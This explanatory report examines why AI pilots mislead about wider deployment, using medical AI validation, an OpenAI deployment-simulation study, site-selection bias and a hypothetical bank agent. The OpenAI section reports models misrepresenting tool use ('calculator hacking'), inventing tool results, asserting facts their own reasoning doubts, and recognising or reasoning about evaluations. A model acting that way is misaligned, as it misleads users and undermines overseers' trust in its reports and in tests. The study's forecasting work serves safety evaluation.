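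Medical imaging provides measured examples, though they compare deployment with a program's training data rather than with a pilot. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a program's F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training settings to 0.653 at a hospital. F1 combines the share of the program's alarms that are right with the share of abnormal scans it finds. Abnormal scans made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital's cases. This difference probably explains some of the fall, because F1 tends to drop when abnormal scans become rarer, even if the program treats each scan as before. But many of the abnormalities it missed were rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in just 0.46% of its training examples.

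Programs that classify skin images show a similar pattern. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of the field, reports that the best program in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy on familiar images to 58.8% on a set that better reflected clinical variety, and had particular trouble with diagnoses absent from its training. The review warns that a system which cannot recognise an unfamiliar input may answer confidently when it would be safer to defer to a person. Deferring would also help the bank, because passing every bereavement case to an employee would replace an unknown failure rate with a known staffing cost. But the agent would still have to recognise those cases, and the pilot contains no evidence that it can.

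### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is only a decision aid, but few AI systems have been evaluated in so many places.

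Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

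*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper by researchers at Michigan Medicine, examined 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Among the patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 (7%) to whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight alerted patients to find one case.

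Much of the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 may come from a different definition of sepsis rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. Epic's developers had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies, and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. No one can tell from the published figures how much of the drop is due to different patients and how much to different definitions.

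Comparisons among hospitals are easier to interpret when they all use the same definition. Patel and colleagues pooled 11 sets of results for the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sets came from a study of networked hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest figures, 0.54 and 0.56, had sepsis in about 12% of admissions, while the two with the highest had it in 4 to 5%. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Even a large, honest and well-run trial at a hospital where the model did well could therefore have provided little evidence about its performance at the hospitals where it did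 worst.

The cases also changed at hospitals that already used the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts around the arrival of COVID-19. Between three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the proportion of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would explain a higher proportion of alerts but not a larger total. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could mislead, because many hospitals had built their response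 to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

Slower changes can do more damage because nobody is looking for them. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) had no access to Epic's product, so for *AI Gone Astray* they built their own models from its list of patient features. They trained the models on intensive-care records from one Boston hospital for 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years.

| Years tested | AUROC with diagnosis codes | AUROC without diagnosis codes |
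|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 0.729 | 0.716 |
| 2011–2013 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| 2014–2016 | 0.578 | 0.721 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.525 | 0.671 |

These figures are for a recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to measurements taken over time. Its performance began to collapse around October 2015, when the hospital switched to the next version of the international diagnosis codes. Patients with diabetes or heart failure kept arriving, but their records now used codes that weren't in the model's training data. For the model, these patients were a new kind of case, like the bereavement conversations at the bank, though a doctor would have seen no difference. A simpler statistical model fell less, from 0.706 to 0.626.

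Yang and colleagues also trained and tested the same kind of network on a random mixture of all the years, a common practice in development. It scored 0.787, which did not reveal the decline. They also found that the correct answers had changed, because the definition of sepsis onset depends on when staff take microbiology samples, and staff took fewer of them early in a patient's stay. The average recorded onset moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. None of these results come from Epic's own model, and a hospital that retrained its model regularly would have avoided some of the decline.

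### The newer version

Epic released a second version in 2022. To counter distribution shift, hospitals train it on their own past patients before using it. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the second version through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

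| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the original, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. It also did about as well as Epic had reported from its own tests, 0.83 to 0.86, so the gap that made the first version notorious has largely closed. Even with local training, the model still did worse in the two systems that consisted only of a large specialist centre, where patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis after admission.

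The thresholds differ between hospitals even more than the accuracy does. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alerts would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own threshold. That makes sense because the model behaves so differently from place to place, but it means that a hospital can't copy another's settings and expect the same results.

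The headline figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model needs a blood count to score patients reliably in the first hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how many patients the model can help.

### What a silent trial at each hospital can catch

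Given such variation, the obvious remedy is to run the model in shadow mode at every hospital before anyone relies on it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this with the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where the model scored adult patients over 198,494 visits from March to August 2024 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

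The silent trial gave the hospitals a local threshold and an estimate of the workload before any alerts went out. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model's performance also varied between departments. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so a silent trial confined to the emergency department would have overestimated performance elsewhere in the hospital.

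Because nobody acted on the scores, Dutta and colleagues could grade the same predictions for the same patients against several definitions of sepsis. This isolates the effect of changing what counts as sepsis more cleanly than the Michigan study could. Under the definition common in research, which the hospitals had used to train the model, 5,832 visits involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. Under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 2,366 visits did and the AUROC was 0.94. Under the definition the government uses for surveillance, 3,881 did and the AUROC was 0.85. A hospital that adopts the model to improve its Medicare results can therefore reasonably expect different performance from one that adopts it to find more sepsis.

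A silent trial provides little evidence about groups with few cases. Among 1,397 admissions through obstetrics, there was one sepsis case under two of the definitions and none under the third, so there is almost no evidence of how well the model would work for women in labour. A silent trial also can't show the effects of later changes, such as a new coding system or a pandemic. Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but their study period was less than six months. A hospital could keep comparing scores with outcomes after launch, but the alerts may then influence the outcomes.

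Alerts can affect which patients count as having sepsis. Under the research definition, a patient counts only if staff order both antibiotics and a culture and the patient shows signs of organ damage. An alert may lead a doctor to order both, which helps make the alert correct. The four-system study by Wong, Currey and colleagues was open to this effect because the new version was already sending alerts. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch and that the new version only replaced an older source of alerts. The original version ran silently during the study, so any remaining effect would have made the new version look better in the comparison.

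This loop cannot arise in shadow mode, so it doesn't distort the measured accuracy. But shadow mode also leaves out clinicians' responses, and Dutta and colleagues say that good statistical performance there does not necessarily mean clinical benefit. They found only one study of the Epic model that suggested better outcomes, and it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

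The developer of a chat model has an advantage over a hospital because it already has a vast record of what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI uses such a record to simulate deployment.

One way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. Each conversation is cut off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the live product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet catalogued. For each known kind, another model grades the replies under fixed instructions, and the share it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same graders examine the new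 model's real replies, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

In the notation above, the method estimates the new model's failure rate on cases drawn from P, where P is what users asked the old model. It needs no weights because its cases come from the whole range of ordinary use rather than a few sites. But it assumes that users will ask the new model much the same things.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment or the encouragement of delusions, and nine covered mainly misaligned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. The sample included only conversations with the "Thinking" models, from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their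 data. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside software, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions cover much of what companies do with the models, and would also cover the bank's agent.

#### The preregistered tests

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered three hypotheses. The main one was that the simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming that each would stay the same as under the previous model. This hypothesis failed, as the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count, so large misses on common behaviours weigh heavily. Most of the penalty came from two such misses. One was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses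 its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The other was on presenting facts as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that they are not.

The researchers also predicted that the simulation would beat OpenAI's existing method, which tests new models on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. It did in six of the nine categories where a comparison was possible (p = 0.047), but this cannot count as confirmation because the researchers found and corrected an error in the existing method's forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The team registered a first set of forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. With the first set, neither comparison was statistically significant.

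The remaining hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and the audit after release found none. This result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is one case identified in hindsight: calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before that release if OpenAI had been running the audit then.

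#### Direction and size of the errors

The simulation was better than the older method at forecasting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the older method could also make a forecast. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the older method in 7 (54%). Three of the older method's six misses were ties on extremist content, where its difficult prompts produced no failures from either model and so gave no direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly forecast the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

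These figures are encouraging, but they cover only large changes, and a developer can't tell which changes are large until after release. For someone deciding whether to release a model, the relevant comparison is over all 27 comparable cases, large and small. The simulation was right in 20 of them and the older method in 16.

OpenAI reports that its forecasts of the rates were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. That is accurate enough for many decisions, and some forecasts were much closer. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, three times as often as its predecessor, and the simulation had forecast 198.2. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues accept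 that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

To find the source of such errors, they reran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that users had had with it. Because these conversations came from the model's own users, any gap between the simulated and real rates must come from an unfaithful test environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on these conversations with its simulated behaviour on conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Both simulations used the same environment, so the gap between them measures the effect of the shift in conversations.

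The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated replies with different software from the live product, which it has since fixed. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so a good forecast does not by itself prove that both were small.

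This moderately supports premise 2. Between one version of a popular chatbot and the next, the mix of conversations changed too little to spoil most forecasts. But this was a mild test, since the versions were only a few months apart and the product and presumably many of the users were the same. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. This variation is a reason to base forecasts on the most recent conversations available.

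A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when the simulation started from these conversations, and it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time. Conversations two or three years old were therefore still somewhat useful, at least for a chat model whose users mostly want the same sort of help they wanted then.

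#### Recognisability as a test

Another advantage of deployment simulation is that a model is less likely to recognise it as a test, because it replays conversations that were once real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own behaviour and judge whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

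The researchers also monitored the model's reasoning. In traditional alignment evaluations, the model stated that it was undergoing such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.84% to 76% of evaluation samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

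#### From chat to agents

All the forecasts above concern single replies from a chat model. An agent's behaviour also depends on files, databases and the results of its earlier actions, and a developer cannot test an unreleased agent on live systems because it might damage them. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This shows that the simulated sessions were realistic, but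 it does not yet show that forecasts based on them are accurate for agents.

Rare failures remain a problem because OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the bank, a failure occurring at that rate would still happen at least 50 times a year.

The bank could still borrow the idea. Its other branches have years of written exchanges between customers and staff, and it could have the agent answer a sample of them, using simulated accounts, before it serves those customers. The sample would include bereavement cases and farm loans in roughly their true proportions, so the bank could estimate the agent's failure rate on them. The test would still differ from the rollout, because the agent would answer one message at a time, and the customers who wrote those messages thought they were writing to a person and had not yet learned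 how readily the agent refunds a fee.

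## How trial sites and users are chosen, and how that biases results

Suppose the bank asked for volunteers and five branch managers came forward. Managers who volunteer probably like new technology, have staff with time to spare, and serve customers who are mostly comfortable using the bank's app. The agent may do worse at other branches, even if customers there ask the same mix of questions. The third premise, that the pilot's sites and users are typical, would then be false.

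Site selection bias arises when the factors that lead a site to join a trial also affect the trial's result. The best measurement of it is in Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), which concerns letters about household electricity rather than AI.

### The assumption about sites

In Allcott's notation, each person i has two potential outcomes: Y_i(1) with the programme and Y_i(0) without it. The programme's effect on that person is the difference, τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). At the bank, Y might be the money a customer loses through bad service, and τ the change in that loss when the agent serves the customer instead of an employee. X_i stands for everything the bank has recorded about the customer, such as age and type of account. D_i is 1 for people in the pilot and 0 for people in the places the bank wants to make predictions about. External unconfoundedness is the assumption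 that

D_i ⊥ (Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)) | X_i

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those in the pilot must respond to the programme in the same way as those outside it. The bank can correct for differences in recorded characteristics by reweighting, but not for differences in things it never recorded, such as how patiently a branch's staff explain the agent to customers. Another assumption, external overlap, requires that every kind of person in the rollout had some chance of being in the pilot. It fails for the bereavement cases, which never came up at the five branches.

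To extrapolate from one site to another, the bank would have to assume that the effect is the same at both for people with the same characteristics, which Allcott considers rarely plausible. With many sites, a weaker assumption is enough:

E[τ_s(x) | D_s = 1] = E[τ_s(x) | D_s = 0]

Here τ_s(x) is the average effect at site s on people with characteristics x, and D_s is 1 for sites in the trial. Individual sites may differ as long as the differences average out. They will if someone chooses many sites at random, but there is no general reason to expect this when sites decide for themselves whether to take part.

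The bank's pilot has no comparison group, so it gives the failure rate with the agent but not the agent's effect on that rate. To apply the rate to other branches, the bank needs the same kind of assumption, but only about Y_i(1), the outcome with the agent.

### An energy programme tested 111 times

Opower, an American company, sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to use less. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tried the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The letters were much the same everywhere, each trial had a control group, and only about 0.6% of the households that received them opted out in the first year. Each trial's result was therefore trustworthy for its own site, and Allcott could examine how well the results from the first ten sites predicted those from the other 101.

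He had detailed data on about 508,000 households at the first ten sites. He used two methods, a linear model and a form of reweighting, to adjust for differences between these households and later ones, such as home size and whether the home had electric heating.

| Sites | Average first-year saving in electricity |
|---|---|
| First ten, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101, predicted with the linear model | 1.92% |
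| Later 101, predicted by reweighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101, measured | 1.26% |

Before rounding, the predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about a half and a third of the true effect. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Sampling error cannot explain them, since the standard errors were all below 0.1 points. The linear adjustment made the forecast worse. More of the later homes had electric heating, and those homes had saved more at the early sites, so the adjustment raised the prediction when it should have lowered it.

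Part of the bias arose within utilities. Many began with the customers who used the most electricity, since they had the most to save, and extended the programme to others if it went well. Each new group saved on average 0.09 points less than the utility's previous group. When Allcott adjusted for the groups' electricity use, the decline shrank to 0.06 points.

Differences between utilities also contributed. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their residents responded to it more. Investor-owned utilities, which usually have little financial reason to help customers save electricity, tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers then responded less, perhaps because they trusted information from the company less. This bias can arise without anyone deliberately choosing favourable sites.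 Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to get their first ten, went ahead with whoever agreed, and had little idea where the letters would work best. The bank could introduce the same bias in good faith by asking which branches were interested.

Allcott explains why ten successful trials in different parts of the country were not strong evidence. Averaging over more sites removes only accidental differences between them. If early adopters are systematically more responsive, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the effect on early adopters. Allcott checked this by predicting the average of all 111 sites from the first few, then adding sites in the order they had started. The error did not come close to that of a random sample until only the last 10 to 30 sites were missing.

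Correcting for known differences between utilities did not solve the problem either. The correction was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and even with all 111 sites, the utilities' size, ownership and other recorded characteristics explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. With five branches, the bank cannot realistically work out which branch characteristics matter.

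The size of Opower's bias does not carry over to AI, because Allcott measured an average saving across whole populations and the bank is worried about rare failures. But the results of the letters were in one way easier to generalize to new sites, since every household got nearly the same letter and local employees didn't have to do anything. An agent depends on the staff who take over its difficult conversations and on the records it reads, and both vary between branches.

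### Hospitals that take part in trials

Medical trials have a similar problem. Of the 4,653 US hospitals that Allcott examined, 1,722 had hosted at least one drug trial and 1,265 had hosted a trial of surgery or radiation. The hospitals that hosted surgery or radiation trials had 256 more beds on average than other hospitals and offered about six more of 21 advanced technologies. They also made more use of electronic medical records, which a program like Epic's sepsis model needs to work. Fewer of their patients died of heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. But patients rated their doctors and nurses lower for communication, and these hospitals had more hospital-acquired conditions, possibly because they treat sicker people.

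Carotid endarterectomy, an operation on the main artery of the neck meant to prevent strokes, shows how such differences can matter. Two large trials found that it worked, but they admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. Its use nearly doubled after the trials. In *Variation in Carotid Endarterectomy Mortality in the Medicare Population*, Wennberg, Lucas and colleagues (1998) examined all 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

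| Setting | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Trial of patients with symptoms | 0.6% |
| Trial of patients without symptoms | 0.1% |
| Medicare patients at the 86 trial hospitals | 1.4% |
| Other hospitals, many such operations | 1.7% |
| Other hospitals, average number | 1.9% |
| Other hospitals, few | 2.5% |

The choice of hospitals explains only some of the gap. Even at the hospitals that took part, the death rate among Medicare patients was more than twice that in either trial, presumably because the trials were also selective about surgeons and patients. The bank could make the same mistake even at typical branches if it let staff steer confused or angry customers away from the agent during the pilot.

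Other researchers found smaller gaps for some patients. *Can randomized trial outcomes for carotid endarterectomy be achieved in community-wide practice?* reviewed the hospital charts of more than 20,000 Medicare patients in ten states. Among patients with symptoms, 6.9% had a stroke or died, close to the 6.5% in the trial. Among patients without symptoms, the figure was 3.8%, compared with 1.5% in the trial. HealthDay reported that among 3,283 patients in western Canada, results in routine practice matched the trials for patients with symptoms and were slightly worse for the rest. Despite these averages, about 45% of the Canadian hospitals had more complications than guidelines recommend. Since the gap varied so much for a single operation, no standard adjustment to a trial result could predict the results in ordinary hospitals.

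### Where medical AI is developed and tested

AI-related clinical trials are concentrated in a few regions. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identified 8,532 such trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, as of April 2026. More than 80% of those with a known location were in western Europe, North America or East Asia, while Africa, South America and South Asia together had under 5%. Academic and non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of the trials. A US register may miss trials elsewhere, but *Beyond the Growth* (2025), which used the World Health Organization's international platform, also found that a few countries dominated.

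The data that developers build on is also geographically skewed. According to *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), 70% of the tasks in these competitions used data from the United States and 1% used data from Africa. Many studies also involve only one hospital. In *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Impact of Implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers endoscopy of the nose, throat and upper digestive tract, 78.3% of the studies were single-centre. Pilots are rare in poorer countries. In *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* (2026), only 12 studies (2.5%) reported clinical deployment, with almost none in the poorest countries.

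Concentrating trials in a few places can bias results because a system may work less well elsewhere. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country. In tests in the country or city where they were developed, the systems were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the systems were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

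The systems' accuracy was therefore about nine points lower outside the region where they were developed, while the clinicians' was only one point lower. This suggests that harder cases were not the main reason for the systems' lower accuracy, though the two sets of studies covered different diseases and systems. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar patients from that of differences in how hospitals work. The studies date from January 2024 or earlier, so newer systems may lose less accuracy in new regions. Still, a hospital far from where a system was developed has little reason to expect the advantage found in the developer's own region.

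### Volunteers among customers and staff

People within a site also choose whether to take part. Opower avoided most of this self-selection by sending its letters to everyone in the treatment group unless they objected. A bank is more likely to let customers choose between the agent and a human, at least at first.

Suppose 40% of the bank's customers are confident with such tools and the agent makes an error in 0.2% of their conversations. The other 60% explain themselves less clearly, and the agent's error rate with them is 0.8%. The error rate across all customers would be 0.56%. If half of the confident customers accept the offer but only a tenth of the others do, 77% of the pilot's users will be confident ones and the pilot will show an error rate of 0.34%. When the bank later removes the choice, the error rate will rise by about two thirds. The bank could correct for this by reweighting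 if it knew which customers were confident, but few banks record that. Randomising among the volunteers would give a fair comparison between the agent and the staff, but only for the kind of customer who volunteers.

Relying on employees who volunteer may bias results more than the choice of site does. Volunteers are likely to read the agent's replies carefully, learn its weaknesses and report faults, whereas an employee who never wanted the agent may approve its suggestions without looking or avoid it altogether. In a trial of a decision aid, the difference between keen and reluctant staff could account for most of the result.

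Whole organisations also decline to take part. Allcott notes that when evaluators of a US job-training programme in the 1980s asked 200 centres to join randomised trials, 16 eventually agreed. Economists suspected that the 16 were unusual but could not prove it, because with about 270 people per centre they could not even establish that the programme's effect varied between centres. A bank with small pilots at a few branches would have the same difficulty showing whether those branches were unusual.

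### Expanding the pilot that looked best

Large organisations often run several pilots and expand the most successful. Suppose the bank tries 20 agents from different suppliers, each for 1,000 conversations, and every one of them in fact solves 70% of customers' problems. Chance will still make the measured rates differ, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The agent with the best pilot result should therefore show a rate of about 72.7%, even though it is no better than the others. If the bank expands that agent's use to 10 million conversations a year, it will solve about 270,000 fewer problems than the pilot led managers to expect.

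Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.16 standard errors for the best of five to 2.51 for the best of 100.

In practice some agents are better than others. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the standard deviation due to chance, the agent with the highest score would score about 73.8% and have an expected true rate of 71.9%. Only half of its lead over the average would be expected to be real, because the real share equals the variance of the true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. Choosing this agent is still sensible, but the bank should expect its true rate to be lower than its score. Chance mattered less in Opower's trials, which had tens of thousands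 of households at a typical site. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.45 points and an average standard error of 0.18, so chance accounted for only about a sixth of the variance.

The winner's curse is more dangerous for serious failures, because an agent can easily have a clean record by chance. Suppose the bank ran 20 pilots of 20,000 conversations, each with an agent that had only a 5% chance of finishing without a serious failure. The chance that at least one pilot was clean would be 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If the bank chose a clean pilot and applied the rule of three to it, it would be ignoring the other 19. To keep the 95% standard when it can choose any clean pilot out of 20, the bank has to use about 6/n instead of 3/n, which doubles the upper bound from 1,500 serious failures a year to about 3,000. Testing the chosen agent again on new conversations would avoid the problem,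 because the bank would not have used those results to choose it.

### Publishing only the successes

The bank needs a strong prior to rely on a clean pilot, and the best support for that prior would be a long record of similar agents at other banks. But the bank would learn about most of those agents from what their owners choose to announce. If half of all pilots succeeded, and banks announced 60% of the successes and 5% of the failures, 92% of the announced pilots would be successes.

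Nobody knows what share of pilots have disclosed outcomes, but such outcomes are clearly scarce. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counted 93 new uses of AI announced by 50 large banks in the second quarter of 2026, a record. Only 27% came with a disclosed outcome, down from 41% in the previous quarter. Evident counts publicly announced uses, so a pilot that a bank quietly dropped would not appear. The uses it documents also come disproportionately from a few banks. In 2025, according to Finadium, a financial news site, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, CommBank and ANZ accounted for 35% of the uses Evident had documented.

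Announcements about agents are especially hard to interpret. Agents made up 31% of the new uses in the first quarter of 2026, twice their share in the quarter before. But *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about banks' claims, because there is no clear definition of an agent and no agreed way to measure the return on one. Armand Angeli of the French network of chief financial officers told Global Finance that very few true uses exist. In the worldwide survey by Garvey and colleagues, 53% of financial firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI yet reported high maturity in generative AI and agents, so some of the reported maturity may be modest.

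Details that would let an outsider judge a deployment are even rarer. CIO Dive reported in 2025 that nine of the 50 banks Evident studied had documented agents in pilots or production, and that only BNY, Capital One and JPMorgan Chase had disclosed anything about how their agents were built. Finadium, also reporting on Evident's research, noted that BNY and Capital One kept people involved at every step, so even an accurate success story from either bank would be weak evidence about an agent working alone.

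Banks may withhold results for reasons other than failure, however. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, Evident's chief executive, said in a statement carried by Finadium that many banks are still learning to calculate returns and hold back results because of competitors or regulators. Reports of failure can also mislead. After a group at MIT claimed that 95% of businesses were getting no return from generative AI, Mousavizadeh and Ayles objected in *What people miss about AI and ROI* that the group had considered only financial returns over six months, when banks should expect to wait years. The objection is sound, although Evident sells research on banks' AI and so benefits when the subject looks promising.

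Medicine has a partial solution, because researchers commonly register trials before the results are known. *Beyond the Growth* cites an earlier review in which most published randomised trials of AI had positive results, and points out that a register also includes unpublished trials. Outsiders can at least use a register to count the trials whose results never appeared, but banks have no comparable list of pilots.

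### When favourable sites are a reasonable place to start

Selection can also make a pilot look worse than the rollout. An organisation that likes to innovate may already have solved the problem by other means, which leaves a new programme less to improve. Allcott found some selection of this kind. Investor-owned utilities, where the letters worked less well, eventually made up 74% of Opower's partners but only 15% of other utilities. On its own, this would make the 111 trials understate the effect of a national programme. But the partners' wealth and environmentalism had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Adjusting for observable characteristics reduced the predicted national saving from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion.

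A pilot at an excellent site can understate both the benefits and the dangers of an AI system. Good clinicians make few mistakes for a decision aid to prevent, so the aid appears to add little. They also catch most of its bad advice, so it appears safer than it would be elsewhere. A site may also be unusually well prepared for the technology, as was Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, when it tested an assistant based on a language model. An unusually difficult site makes a system appear less safe than it would be elsewhere. For example, a bank that pilots an agent at its most troublesome branch may reject it even though it would have done well at most others.

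Allcott does not fault the utilities for starting with the people most likely to respond, since this gives the best return on the money when a programme can grow only slowly or nobody is sure that it works. A bank piloting an AI system also has a safety reason to start with attentive staff and straightforward customers, because they make harm less likely while the bank is still finding faults. The bank should not give up a randomised comparison to include more typical branches. Allcott estimated the effect at the first ten sites without using their control groups, by comparing electricity use before and after the letters arrived. Those estimates were too high by 1.2 percentage points or more, about twice the worst error from extrapolating the randomised results to other sites.

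A pilot at favourable sites can still show that a system does not work. If the agent gives harmful advice at branches with keen staff and easy customers, the bank can expect at least as much trouble elsewhere and end the rollout. A good result at those branches supports expansion mainly to similar ones. Before expanding more widely, the bank could choose some of the next branches at random or, as Allcott suggests, try harder to recruit reluctant partners, in this case the managers who turned down the first pilot.

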